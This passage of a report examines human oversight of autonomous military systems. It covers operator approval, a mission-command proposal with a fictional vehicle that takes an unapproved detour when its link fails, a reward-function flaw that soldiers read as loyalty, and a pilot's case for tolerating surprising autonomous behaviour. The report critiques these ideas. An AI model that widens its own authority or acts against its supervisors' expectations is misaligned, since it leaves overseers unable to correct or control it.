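Some militaries require human approval even when the machine could act without it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drone, which can find and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still had to approve each attack. Of these weapons, the Altius comes closest to asking, but it requests permission at a fixed point, however certain its software is, while the agents in the earlier sections ask for information when they need it.

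People who favour human approval argue that killing requires a human decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the defence bill, told NOTUS that lethal decisions require a conscience. AP reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful.

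The main argument for supervision is that operators don't have time to approve each interception. At 30 seconds each, approving the 100 interceptions in the airport simulator's overload attack would take 50 minutes, but the attackers can arrive in under two minutes. An operator with so little time can only approve everything, approve nothing or let the machine decide.

Approval can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. They also distinguish teaching a system from overseeing its decisions in use. An expert's advice during training does not provide oversight of the agent's decisions in the field.

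Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over 100 studies in which people and AI made decisions or created things together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It did better when people were more capable than the AI, and worse when the AI was more capable. If this holds for weapons, human approval will add less accuracy as the software improves. Approval could still be worth having, because accuracy does not determine who is responsible for a death.

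### Giving the machine an intent

In April 2026, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues proposed in *Meaningful Human Command* to replace "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate. They find four elements in existing definitions of control: trained operators with clear information, the means and enough time to intervene, thorough testing, and accountability from design to retirement. They object that continuous supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on communication links that an enemy can break.

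Their alternative adapts mission command, in which officers tell subordinates a mission's purpose and limits but not how to carry it out. In a fictional example, a commander has an uncrewed ground vehicle take a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks one that is partly hidden and orders the vehicle to report if its exposure to detection rises above a limit, and to send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

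On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so the vehicle slows down, which adds 2% to 3%, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not arrived, and takes the detour because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier's life. The commander approves when the message gets through.

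This vehicle is much more like the agents in this report than the weapons in Ukraine are, because it contacts a person only under certain conditions. But the commander sets those conditions beforehand, based on time and exposure. A short detour through a field nobody had checked for mines would meet neither condition, so the vehicle would not need to report it. The order also did not specify what to do if nobody replied. The vehicle made the right choice because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the story that way, and they present no test of a real vehicle.

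Hepworth and colleagues disagree most sharply with the Red Cross about predictability. They accept that it may be impossible to predict a machine's every action, and want to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences instead. The Red Cross considers unpredictability a reason to ban a weapon. Also, if a vehicle widens its own authority when the link fails, an enemy with a jammer can decide when it acts without supervision. Hepworth and colleagues would answer that human subordinates lose contact too, and armies rely on their judgment. But they concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines.

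They also warn that soldiers may misread a machine's behaviour. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a flaw in its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data, and the soldiers take this for loyalty. A commander who misunderstands why a vehicle behaves well may trust it in a situation where the same flaw is dangerous.

### When a surprise is useful

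The test pilot in War on the Rocks worked on collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed ones. In his view, an autonomous aircraft can act correctly in a way its supervisor did not expect. Current procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a fault. If supervisors stop everything they do not understand, he argues, the Air Force will have paid billions of dollars for ordinary drones.

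He gives the example of an aircraft patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, while the software might cut across the area to cover more ground. Like the scout's unmapped riverbed, that route might be better than the familiar one.

The useful surprise in his article is hypothetical, and his account of a real flight supports caution at least as well. The first time the software flew one of these aircraft, it only had to hold a set height and speed and stay inside an area on a map. It made an unexpected and inappropriate turn, and he sent it on a planned heading to avoid the risk of a collision. He had an expert on call, which a pilot in combat would not have.

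The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual that would help supervisors tell the two apart. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, since a task that is easy for a person, such as staying inside an oddly shaped area, may be hard for a program. Crews would compare the day's expected conditions with the software's training, and estimate risk as a probability that takes into account how much attention the operator can spare. They would be doing by hand the checks for unfamiliar states described in earlier sections. Crews can do this before take-off without a radio link, but only for conditions they expect.

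He expects that software may one day control the aircraft from engine start to landing, but he does not extend the argument to selecting targets or using weapons. If the software flies an unexpected patrol route, a supervisor can correct it on the next lap, but no one can undo an attack.
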